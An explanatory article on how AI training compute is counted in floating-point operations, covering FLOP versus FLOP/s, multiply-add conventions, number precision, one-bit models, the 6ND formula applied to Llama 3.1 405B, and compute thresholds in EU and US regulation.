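# Measuring AI training compute in floating-point operations

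## What training compute is and why it is counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training a large language model in the mid-2020s takes roughly 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Researchers use the figure to compare models and to forecast how well larger ones will perform. Since 2023 governments have also used it to decide which developers must follow certain safety rules.

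In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a paper on the regulatory use of training compute, Heim and Koessler (2024) describe a model as a large collection of numbers (its parameters) arranged in a certain way (its architecture). Training exposes the model to data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, and training compute is the total number of operations over the whole of training. It is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), not in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed.

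A floating-point number is the computer's version of scientific notation. The number 6,250 can be written as 6.25 × 10³, and a computer similarly stores a sign, a few significant digits and an exponent, all in binary. The point is called "floating" because the exponent moves it, which lets the same small number of bits hold both very large and very small values. The number format sets how many bits each number gets (16 and 8 are common in AI training). Adding or multiplying two such numbers is one floating-point operation. Most training currently uses floating-point numbers, but Heim and Koessler point out that the concept of training compute does not depend on them and that future systems might train mostly with whole-number arithmetic.

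### One small layer, counted by hand

The models in question are neural networks, which consist of layers. Take a layer that turns three input numbers into two output numbers. It has one parameter for each pairing of an input with an output, so six. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 3, and the parameters leading to the first output are 0.5, −1 and 2. The first output is then

(2 × 0.5) + (1 × −1) + (3 × 2) = 6

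which takes three multiplications and two additions. The second output needs the same amount of work with its own three parameters. That makes six multiplications and four additions, ten operations altogether.

The usual convention, though, gives 12 FLOP. A chip typically computes such a sum by keeping a running total that starts at zero. At each step it multiplies one input by one parameter and adds the product to the total. Six of these multiply-adds, at two FLOP each, make 12. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a public database of AI models, gives the same rule in its guide *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*. A layer with N inputs and M outputs has about N × M parameters and takes about 2 × N × M FLOP. The two ways of counting differ noticeably in the small example only because the layer is tiny. With 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a layer has about 4.2 million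 parameters and takes about 8.4 million FLOP, and the two counts differ by 0.05%.

The forward pass runs an input through all the layers in turn. In a language model, the input is text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the forward pass produces a probability for every token that might come next. In an example from *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026), the sentence is "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate". The prediction error for that token is the negative natural logarithm of its probability. The error is about 0.7 if the probability was one half, and about 3 if it was one in twenty. The loss is the average error over many tokens, and pre-training tries to reduce it.

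To do that, the computer has to work out which way to move each parameter. It does this in the backward pass, which starts from the error at the end and goes back through the layers. At the toy layer, the backward pass computes two things. The first is how much the loss would change if each of the six parameters moved slightly. This takes six multiply-adds, each of which multiplies the error signal at an output by the value of an input and adds the result to a running total kept across many tokens. The second is the error signal for the previous layer, which takes six more multiply-adds, one for each parameter.

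| Step, for the layer with three inputs and two outputs | Multiply-adds | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 6 | 12 |
| Backward pass: how each parameter should change | 6 | 12 |
| Backward pass: error signal for the layer before | 6 | 12 |
| Total | 18 | 36 |

So the backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, which is also the ratio Epoch AI recommends for estimates. The first layer of a network is an exception, because it has no layer before it and can skip the last job. Updating the parameters takes some arithmetic too, but developers usually do this once for a whole batch of tokens (25,000 in one well-known model from 2017), so its share is small enough to ignore. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters and train on trillions of tokens, and most of the zeros in a figure like 10²⁵ come from multiplying those two numbers.

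### The stages of a training project

Pre-training comes first. Pachocki (2026), writing as chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, describes it in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a predictor on a very large body of data. A language model repeats the task from the chocolate example across a large collection of text. The arithmetic is regular because the text already exists and each token goes through one forward and one backward pass every time it comes up in training.

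Post-training then refines the result. Part of it is fine-tuning on examples of good answers, which works much like pre-training but on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. According to Raschka, pre-training supplies knowledge and post-training lets the model access it.

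Reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal while the pre-training loss stays the same. Three successive Anthropic models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical pre-training losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), a news report on Kaplan's article. Counting operations is also less regular than in pre-training. Every attempt requires forward passes before anyone knows whether it is any good, and a second model that scores the attempts needs forward passes of its own.

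Two further activities, generating synthetic data and distillation, have no fixed place in the order. Synthetic data is training data produced by a model, and developers can use it in pre-training or post-training. Distillation trains one model to imitate the outputs of another, called the teacher, which is usually larger and itself took a lot of computation to train. In both cases, much of the computation takes place in a model other than the one finally sold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, adds self-play, in which a system generates its own training material by playing against itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did. According to the study, self-play is now emerging in language models, and all of these techniques blur what used to be separate phases.

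A compute total that covers only pre-training leaves out more than it used to. Epoch AI puts pre-training at 90 to 99% of all training compute when the EU was drafting its AI Act. In 2024, Heim and Koessler found that fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model built for step-by-step reasoning.

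### What the count is for

The simplest use of an operation count is to compare training runs. Hours of computer time don't work well for this, because a new chip does far more arithmetic in an hour than an old one, while an operation is the same today as it was in 1958. *Please Report Your Compute*, a 2023 opinion article in a computer science magazine, puts the training of the Perceptron, an early neural network from 1958, at 7 × 10⁵ FLOP, or about 19,000 forward and backward passes through the toy layer above. Epoch AI estimates that the original Transformer of 2017, whose design most language models still follow, took about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, took up to 3 × 10²⁵. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), the first model it estimated at more than 10²⁶ was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025. A summary of Epoch AI's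 findings lists its successor, Grok 4, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶, and says that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

Newer and better models do not always take more compute to train. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and according to Kaplan, some of these advanced the state of the art.

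A second use is forecasting, by way of scaling laws. These are regularities that researchers have found by training many models of different sizes: as compute grows, loss falls along a predictable curve. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, describes the curve as a power law, which in its simplest form is

$L = a\,C^{-b}$

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. On a chart with logarithmic scales this is a straight line. If b were 0.05, say, ten times the compute would lower the loss by about 11%, and another factor of ten would lower it by 11% again. Similar curves relate loss to the number of parameters and the amount of data. A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the line, and estimate what a large one will achieve before paying for it. The pattern also shows up across companies: Erben and colleagues reproduce a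 chart of 231 language models in which the larger runs tend to reach a lower loss.

The forecast is of loss, and people usually care about something else. Erben and colleagues find that compute weakly predicts performance averaged over many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. The curve also holds only for a given way of training, because better methods reach a lower loss with the same compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Larger training runs and better methods could each account for part of that. OpenAI plotted the losses against dates, and without compute figures the chart cannot separate the two explanations. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training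 FLOP on the horizontal axis.

The third use is in law. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. EU guidance treats 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. The other main threshold is 10²⁶, used in California's SB 53 and in a US executive order that is no longer in force. Heim and Koessler give several reasons why a regulator might use training compute instead of a more direct measure of danger. A developer can estimate it before training begins and calculate it at little expense, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. Compute also costs money, so the burden of regulation falls on developers who can afford it. They recommend it only as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look.

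How well the filter works depends on the threshold. Anthropic backed SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ instead. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argues that the higher threshold could miss some capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

### Why the total is always worked out

All of these uses require a count of the operations that went into a model, but there is no equivalent of an electricity meter to provide it. Software tools called profilers are meant to count operations as a program runs, but Epoch AI found that their counts can be far too high or far too low, partly because they leave out some kinds of operation. *Please Report Your Compute* concluded in 2023 that no tool could count operations both automatically and precisely, and asked the makers of AI software to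 build one in.

People therefore calculate the total from the model's design and the amount of training data, as with the toy layer, or from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran. AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. Where a developer has disclosed too little for either calculation, Epoch AI has estimated a language model's total from its scores on standard tests.

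Outside estimates of training compute can be far off. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes such estimates on the web forum LessWrong, had guessed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In a discussion that backslashN (2026) began in *backslashN's Shortform*, Nesov concluded after Anthropic's disclosure in December 2026 that several of them had probably taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP. To fit the lower figure, Nesov had to revise guesses about the number format, the share of the chips' maximum speed that was used, the number of parameters and the amount of training data per parameter.

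Even a developer with full records has to choose how to count training compute, because there is no standard method. Heim and Koessler acknowledged this in 2024 but thought the exact details were not critical, given that the compute of the largest runs was growing about fourfold every year. That seems right for a chart that spans twenty powers of ten, but it is less convincing for a legal threshold, where a model could come out at 0.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by one reasonable method and 1.2 × 10²⁵ by another. The 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, who included Heim, lists the lack of a standard method as one of the challenges for the EU's threshold.

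## FLOP counts operations, FLOP/s measures speed

Training compute is a count of operations, in FLOP. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures how fast a chip, or a whole cluster of chips, performs them. The two quantities relate to each other like the length of a journey and the speed of the car:

total (FLOP) = speed (FLOP/s) × time (seconds)

A faster cluster finishes a given training run sooner, but the run still takes the same number of operations.

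The two units are easy to confuse, partly because their names are similar and partly because people often need both at once. Anyone who estimates total FLOP from hardware has to start from the chips' speed in FLOP/s.

### What the final "s" means

| Spelling | Final "s" | Quantity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | none | a count | GPT-4 took up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| FLOPs | plural | a count | GPT-4 took up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs |
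| FLOPS | "per second" | a speed | the chip runs at 10¹⁵ FLOPS |
| FLOP/s | "per second" | a speed | the chip runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s |

*FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, an online guide to compute accounting from May 2026, gives these as the standard meanings. It warns that mixing them up leads to large errors when people compare papers, plan training runs or read a chip's specifications.

FLOPs and FLOPS are easy to confuse because they differ only in whether the last letter is a capital, a difference that is lost in speech and in headings printed in capitals. Lower case can be ambiguous too. The University of Texas at Austin's *Counting flops*, a course unit on matrix arithmetic, uses "flops" for operations but "GFLOPS" for billions of operations per second. Epoch AI avoids this confusion by dropping the plural "s" and writing the speed with a slash. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the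 scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a similar notation but write the speed as "FLOP/second".

Units with prefixes have the same ambiguity. A teraFLOP is 10¹² operations, a petaFLOP 10¹⁵ and an exaFLOP 10¹⁸, but people also use "exaflop machine" to mean a computer that does 10¹⁸ operations per second.

The size of a number is often a better clue than the spelling to whether it is a total or a speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used to train large models, has a peak speed of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or roughly 10¹⁵, with 16-bit numbers. At that speed, one H100 performs 10¹⁸ FLOP in about 17 minutes, and a thousand of them together run at about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. A bare "10¹⁸ FLOPS" could therefore be either a total or a speed. A figure of 10²⁵ can only be a total, because reaching that speed would take about ten billion H100s.

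### From a chip's speed to a training total

Take a chip that runs at exactly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, slightly faster than an H100. To perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, it would need

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁰ seconds

or about 317 years. Developers use thousands of chips at once instead. They also get less than the peak speed out of each, since chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for the results of other calculations. Erben and colleagues put typical utilisation in language model training at between 20% and 60% of the peak. With 10,000 chips at 40%, the cluster's actual speed is

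10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 = 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s

and the same job takes 2.5 million seconds, about 29 days. (A chip's datasheet usually lists several peak speeds, and choosing the right one is a separate problem.)

Utilisation is easy to forget, and leaving it out overstates the compute used. Multiplying the combined peak speed of 10,000 of these chips by 29 days gives 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, two and a half times the actual figure. The run would appear to be well over a threshold it had only just reached.

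By the same arithmetic, a hundred thousand of these chips running for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little more than half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Erben and colleagues report that training leading models usually takes two to four months, and that developers have raised total training compute mainly by adding chips.

Some papers report totals in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work that a machine does in a day if it keeps up a speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

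10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 86,400 seconds = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A petaflop/s-day is a count of operations, despite the "/s" in its name, because multiplying a speed by a length of time cancels the "per second". OpenAI gave the training compute of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, as 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. That total could have come from a machine that sustained one petaFLOP/s for ten years or from one that sustained 100 petaFLOP/s for 36 days.

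Epoch AI rounds the petaflop/s-day to 10²⁰ FLOP, which makes mental arithmetic easier but is about 16% too high. With this rounding, GPT-3 would come out at 3.64 × 10²³ FLOP. The unit suits models from about 2016 onwards because, according to Epoch AI, that is when developers first reported training runs of around one petaflop/s-day. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is nearly 116,000 petaflop/s-days. Recent sources mostly give FLOP directly.

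A petaflop/s-day is also easy to confuse with a day's use of a chip with a peak speed of one petaFLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, such a chip performs only 0.4 petaflop/s-days of computation in a day, so GPT-3's total of 3,640 petaflop/s-days would take it 9,100 days.

### One executive order, two thresholds

US law has used both units. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set separate reporting thresholds for models and clusters, to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own. The model threshold was 10²⁶ operations in training, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and a later order rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

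A FLOP total counts the operations a developer used to train one model, while FLOP/s measures how fast a set of machines can compute. The machines have a speed before anyone trains a model on them, so a government can ask about speed earlier than it can ask about a training total. Under the order, companies had to report the existence and location of large clusters as well as their most compute-intensive models.

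The thresholds do fit together. A cluster exactly at the limit, running at full speed, would reach the model threshold in

10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds

or 11.6 days. At 40% utilisation it would take 29 days, which is still short for a large training run. But a smaller cluster could get there too. One with half the speed would need 58 days at the same utilisation, and its owner would have had no cluster to report. A rule about speed can't replace one about totals, because it places no limit on time.

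Swapping the units would make either threshold useless. A single H100 at full speed would reach a total of 10²⁰ operations in about 28 hours, while a speed of 10²⁶ operations per second would require a hundred billion H100s.

A July 2025 client note from the law firm WilmerHale, *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, confuses FLOP with FLOP/s. It says the guidelines define training compute as the "cumulative number of floating point operations per second (FLOPs)". That definition contradicts itself, because a speed doesn't accumulate over a training run the way a count of operations does. The European Commission's own summary gives 10²³ "floating point operations", without "per second", and the formula in the annex to the guidelines gives the total in FLOP and the speed of the hardware in FLOP/second.

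Taken literally, WilmerHale's version would make the 10²³ threshold a speed, equal to the combined peak of about a hundred million H100s, and the rules for general-purpose models would apply to nobody. PYMNTS, a trade news site, made the same mistake in an article on the guidelines, which expanded FLOP as floating-point operations per second. The *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* from artificialintelligenceact.eu spells the term FLOPs, as WilmerHale does, but expands it correctly.

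The error probably did little harm, because the rest of WilmerHale's note treats the thresholds as totals, and anyone who tried to apply 10²³ as a speed would soon notice the mistake. The same confusion would be more dangerous with a smaller number. If a company declared "10²⁰ FLOPs" of computing capacity, a regulator could not tell whether this meant the speed of a very large cluster or the total operations one chip performs in about a day.

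### Why a multiply-add counts as two

Even with the right unit, two people can get different totals for the same calculation if they disagree about what one operation is. The small layer in the previous section needed six multiply-adds, which came to 12 FLOP. A modern chip performs the multiplication and the addition in a single instruction, called a fused multiply-add (FMA), so counting instructions would give six.

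Chip makers count each fused multiply-add (FMA) as two operations. Technical notes in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US export rule, describe this as an industry convention for datasheets. A course unit from the University of Texas at Austin explains that "for marketing purposes, bigger is better", since counting each FMA as one operation would halve the speed chip makers could advertise.

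There is now a good practical reason to follow the convention. Datasheets use it for speeds, so a total has to use it too before anyone divides that total by a datasheet speed.

Not everyone counts a multiply-add as two operations. Multiplying a matrix of m rows and k columns by one of k rows and n columns takes m × n × k multiply-adds, or 2 × m × n × k FLOP. Some authors leave out the 2 and still call the result a number of operations. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*, this is the most common reason why papers differ by a factor of two. Other authors report multiply-adds under names such as "multadds" or "MACs" (for multiply-accumulate), and the reader has to double the figure to get FLOP. Epoch AI found that some profilers also count a multiply-add as a single FLOP.

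An error of that size can put a model on the wrong side of a legal threshold. If a training run takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual convention, a profiler that counts each multiply-add once would give a count of 0.6 × 10²⁵, and the model would seem to fall well below the EU's threshold. The mistake is also larger than the 30% error that the Commission's guidelines allow. Comparing that profiler's count with a datasheet speed would also make a cluster running at 40% of its peak appear to run at 20%. The opposite mistake is to double a figure that was already in FLOP.

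Running a profiler on a layer with a known FLOP count shows whether it counts a multiply-add as one operation or two. The forward pass through a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs takes about 8.4 million FLOP for one input vector. If the profiler reports 4.2 million, it is counting each multiply-add as one operation.

### The same arithmetic with fewer bits

An operation count has never matched the amount of computational work exactly. The University of Texas at Austin's *Computation with scalars* counts each addition, subtraction or multiplication as one operation, but notes that complex arithmetic takes four times as much work as real arithmetic, and that division takes much more than multiplication. These differences hardly matter in AI training, because nearly all the operations are multiply-adds, but the number format matters much more.

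Halving the number of bits used for each number typically doubles a chip's speed, according to Erben and colleagues. Shorter numbers need less circuitry to multiply and less bandwidth to move to and from memory. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers can halve training time, and on an H100, going from 16 bits to 8 roughly doubles the peak speed again.

The effect on the total depends on how the developer uses the extra speed. Suppose the run of 10²⁵ FLOP that took 10,000 chips 29 days used 16-bit numbers. Training the same model on the same data with 8-bit numbers would take about two weeks if utilisation stayed at 40%. The total would still be 10²⁵ FLOP, because the model would need as many multiplications and additions as before. If the developer instead kept the chips busy for the full 29 days, with a larger model or more data, the total would double to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

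An outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips and the number of days, without knowing the number format, can therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if the rest of the estimate is correct.

All of this assumes that an 8-bit operation should count as much as a 16-bit one. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include several leading AI developers, recommends counting all numerical operations equally, regardless of precision. The Forum argues that the total number of operations is the main driver of a model's capabilities, though it accepts that the underlying workload may differ. The European Commission adopted the same rule in its guidelines without giving a reason.

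Erben and colleagues also recommend counting operations equally, regardless of precision. They report that when two models train with the same number of FLOP, one in 32-bit precision and the other in 16-bit, the 32-bit model performs only marginally better. Doubling the 32-bit model's total would therefore make the count a worse predictor of capability. Weighting by bits would also make a threshold easy to avoid, because a developer could move from 16 bits to 8, report half the total, and release almost the same model.

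This argument works well for the formats that developers of large models have mostly used, but it depends on an observation about those formats and could fail for others. In 2025, 16-bit training was the standard, at least among developers who had published their methods, and Erben and colleagues described 8-bit training only as promising.

Counting all formats equally is also simple. Many training runs mix formats, with some calculations in 16 bits and others in 8 or 32. Anyone calculating the total from the model's design can ignore the format, since it doesn't change the number of operations. The format matters only for estimates based on hardware, which must use the peak speed for that format. If a run changes format partway through, Erben and colleagues recommend using the appropriate speed for each phase.

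A threshold for speed is harder to make independent of format. In July 2024, while the US executive order was still in force, xAI brought a cluster of 100,000 H100s into operation in Memphis. Its peak speed with 16-bit numbers was

100,000 × 989 × 10¹² = 9.89 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s

which is 1% below the order's threshold of 10²⁰. With 8-bit numbers it was about twice the threshold. The order did not name a format. Its phrase "theoretical maximum" suggests the faster figure, and on that reading a cluster of about 50,000 H100s would already have been large enough to report.

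### Export controls weight speed by bits

US controls on the export of AI chips take the other approach. They give each chip a score called total processing performance, or TPP, which the Bureau of Industry and Security defines as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-adds per second, and the 2 turns multiply-adds into operations. The first two factors together are the speed on the datasheet, in trillions of operations per second. The formula then multiplies this by the number of bits. For an H100, if the 8-bit speed is exactly double the 16-bit speed, the calculation runs as follows:

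| Number format | Multiply-adds per second (trillions) | Operations per second (trillions) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 494.5 | 989 | 16 | 15,824 |
| 8-bit | 989 | 1,978 | 8 | 15,824 |

The weighting cancels the gain in speed, so the chip gets the same score with either format. This suits a rule about hardware, because the official reviewing an export licence can't know which format the buyer will use. The strictest category in the 2025 rule starts at a TPP of 4,800, which corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

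US export controls still use TPP. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on sales to China and Macau. Officials now review licence applications case by case, under certain conditions, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, such as Nvidia's H200. As of August 2026, the bureau still required companies to state the total TPP of the items in their licence applications.

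Adjusted peak performance, an older US measure for computer exports, covered only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. It therefore excluded the 16-bit and 8-bit speeds that matter most for AI training.

The difference in purpose explains much of the contrast between the two approaches, but they also give low-bit operations different weights. Suppose a chip maker adds circuits that do 4-bit arithmetic at four times the 16-bit speed. The chip's peak FLOP/s rises fourfold, but its TPP stays the same. If developers can train nearly as good a model with 4-bit numbers, the new chip is far more useful for training, and TPP doesn't reflect the improvement. If they can't, the FLOP/s figure is misleading and TPP is correct to stay the same. Whether equal counting works for training totals and whether bit weighting works for chips therefore both depend on how much worse a model gets when its arithmetic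 is less precise.

### Models with one-bit parameters

The hardest case for equal counting is a model whose parameters have almost no precision at all. In BitNet, a design that researchers published in 2023, each parameter in the main layers is either +1 or −1 when the model uses it. Multiplying by +1 leaves a number alone, and multiplying by −1 flips its sign. Take the inputs from the earlier toy layer, 2, 1 and 3, with the parameters +1, −1 and +1. The output is

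2 − 1 + 3 = 4

and no real multiplication has taken place. According to Erben and colleagues, BitNet's designers showed energy savings of between 8.8 and 38.8 times compared with conventional arithmetic.

Training an ordinary model takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for every token of text. The toy layer, with six parameters, took 36. Erben and colleagues suggest that this coefficient could fall as low as 0.16 for a large BitNet model. They base this on the energy used by a model with 30 billion parameters, which is 7.66 with 16-bit arithmetic and 0.20 with BitNet, in the same unit. The ratio is about 38.3, and 6 divided by 38.3 is 0.16.

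That number conflicts with the study's own annex, where Erben and colleagues recommend that developers count all operations equally regardless of precision, giving 32-bit, 16-bit and 8-bit formats as examples. Under that rule, an addition counts as one operation even if it uses a fraction of the energy. The derivation also mixes inference with training. Erben and colleagues describe the result as an estimate of BitNet's inference compute (the compute for running a finished model), but the 6 they divide covers a forward and a backward pass in training.

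Elsewhere in the same passage they recommend counting the operations the model actually performs, which gives a very different answer. In the forward pass, each one-bit parameter needs one addition and no multiplication, so it takes 1 FLOP instead of 2. The same is true when the backward pass computes the error signal for the previous layer. But the other half of the backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, multiplies an error signal by an input. Neither is a one-bit number, so this step still takes 2 FLOP. The total is 4 FLOP per parameter per token.

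Even 4 may be too low for the work that chips really do. GPUs are built for ordinary multiplication, and developers who train one-bit models on them typically store each +1 or −1 as a 16-bit number and multiply as usual. In that case the chips perform all 6. For a training run that comes to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the usual count, the choices look like this:

| Way of counting a one-bit model | FLOP per parameter per token | Total |
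|---|---|---|
| Everything an ordinary GPU performs | 6 | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Only the operations that one-bit parameters require | 4 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Scaled down by energy use | 0.16 | 5.3 × 10²³ |

The model is above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold with the first two, but below it by a factor of nearly twenty with the third. An energy measure might be useful for estimating electricity bills, for example, but it doesn't count operations, and a developer who applied 0.16 would be abandoning the equal-counting rule.

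Counting operations equally regardless of precision may overstate what a one-bit model can do. The rule is based on a comparison of 32-bit and 16-bit training, where the loss of precision hardly affects the result. That comparison doesn't show that a model with one-bit parameters gets as much out of each operation. If it gets less, its total will make it look more capable than it is, and it will cross a threshold too early. This is the safer error for a first filter, since a closer look can clear the model afterwards.

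The wording of some rules could instead lead to an undercount. BitNet also rounds the inputs of its layers to 8 bits, so a chip designed for it could do much of the forward pass with whole-number additions, which are not floating-point operations. The US executive order covered "integer or floating-point operations", and the Frontier Model Forum includes both. The EU's threshold mentions only floating-point operations, and the sentence on equal counting in the Commission's guidelines refers to "floating-point precision". On a literal reading of the EU texts, a developer could leave the whole-number operations out of the total.

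## Counting operations from a model's design

Anyone who knows a model's design and how much text it trained on can work out its training compute on paper. This is the architecture-based method, and for most language models it comes down to one short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the formula for the Transformer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and the European Commission's guidelines cite them for it.

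### Where the six comes from

The toy layer took 36 FLOP per token for its six parameters, and bigger layers have the same ratio of 6 FLOP per parameter. The forward pass takes 2 of these (one multiply-add) and the backward pass takes 4. Half of the backward pass goes on each parameter's own gradient, meaning how much the loss would change if the parameter moved slightly, and half on the gradient that goes down to the layer before. So each token takes

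2N + 2N + 2N = 6N FLOP

and D tokens take 6ND.

The derivation assumes that every parameter does exactly one multiply-add per token in the forward pass, that training updates every parameter, and that nothing else in the model does much arithmetic. For ordinary language models, the first two assumptions hold almost perfectly. The third is a little less reliable, because attention can add enough arithmetic to matter. Small steps such as normalisation, which rescales the numbers between layers, hardly matter. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) found that the number of parameters in their models' matrices always differed by less than 0.1% from the total number of trainable parameters outside the input embedding.

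### Llama 3.1 405B, matrix by matrix

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. It has 405 billion of them and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

6 × 405 × 10⁹ × 15.6 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

which is nearly four times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives the same figure as its training budget. (The fit is looser elsewhere in the paper. Meta's scaling law paired that budget with 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, which would take 4.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula.)

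The figure of 405 billion can be calculated from the model's design. The model represents each token as a list of 16,384 numbers, and the length of this list is called the model's width. Each of the 126 layers has two parts. The attention part adds information from earlier tokens to each token, using four matrices that produce a query, a key, a value and an output. The key and value matrices are smaller than the other two because the 128 attention heads share eight sets of keys and values. The feed-forward part processes each token separately, using three large matrices.

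| Part of the model | Calculation | Parameters (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | 2 × 16,384 × 16,384 | 0.54 |
| Key and value matrices | 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 | 0.03 |
| Feed-forward matrices | 3 × 16,384 × 53,248 | 2.62 |
| One layer | sum of the above | 3.19 |
| All layers | 126 × one layer | 401.6 |
| Output layer | 128,000 × 16,384 | 2.1 |
| Input embedding | 128,000 × 16,384 | 2.1 |
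| Total | | 405.8 |

The last two parts have one row for each of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The output layer multiplies by all of its parameters to score every token as the next one. The input embedding is a lookup table, so the computer only copies the row for the current token.

Sources differ on how many operations to count for copying a row of the embedding table. Epoch AI counts none. Kaplan and colleagues count four for each number in the row, or about 65,000 for Llama. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) counts the lookup as if the computer multiplied by the whole table, which gives 4.2 billion. The difference matters little for a model this large, because even the highest figure is about 0.5% of the forward pass, but it mattered a great deal for the small models in early scaling studies.

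### The attention term

Some of the arithmetic in attention involves no parameters. To score each earlier token's relevance, the model multiplies the current token's query by that earlier token's key. It then uses the scores to mix the earlier tokens' values. Both steps multiply numbers computed from the text, so a count based on parameters leaves them out.

Call the width d and the length of the text n. For a token with n tokens before it, each of the two steps takes about n × d multiply-adds per layer, which makes 4nd FLOP together. Most tokens have fewer than n before them, because the first token in a text has none and only the last has all of them. The average is about half, so the forward pass takes 2nd FLOP per layer for each token. The backward pass doubles that again, which brings the total to 6nd. For a model with L layers, the formula becomes

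C ≈ 6(N + Lnd)D

In other words, attention costs as much as an extra Lnd parameters would.

Meta trained Llama mostly on sequences of 8,192 tokens. At that length the extra term is

126 × 8,192 × 16,384 ≈ 16.9 billion

or about 4% of the parameter count. Near the end of pre-training, Meta lengthened the sequences in six stages, up to 131,072 tokens, using about 800 billion tokens of text. At the full length the term is 16 times as large, about 271 billion, and adds 67% to the cost of each token. Meta gives this as its reason for leaving long sequences until last.

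With all 800 billion tokens treated as if they came in sequences of the full length, the whole count looks like this:

| Operations | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, without the input embedding | 6 × 403.7 billion × 15.6 trillion | 3.78 × 10²⁵ |
| Attention, shorter sequences | 6 × 16.9 billion × 14.8 trillion | 0.15 × 10²⁵ |
| Attention, longest sequences | 6 × 271 billion × 0.8 trillion | 0.13 × 10²⁵ |
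| Total | | 4.06 × 10²⁵ |

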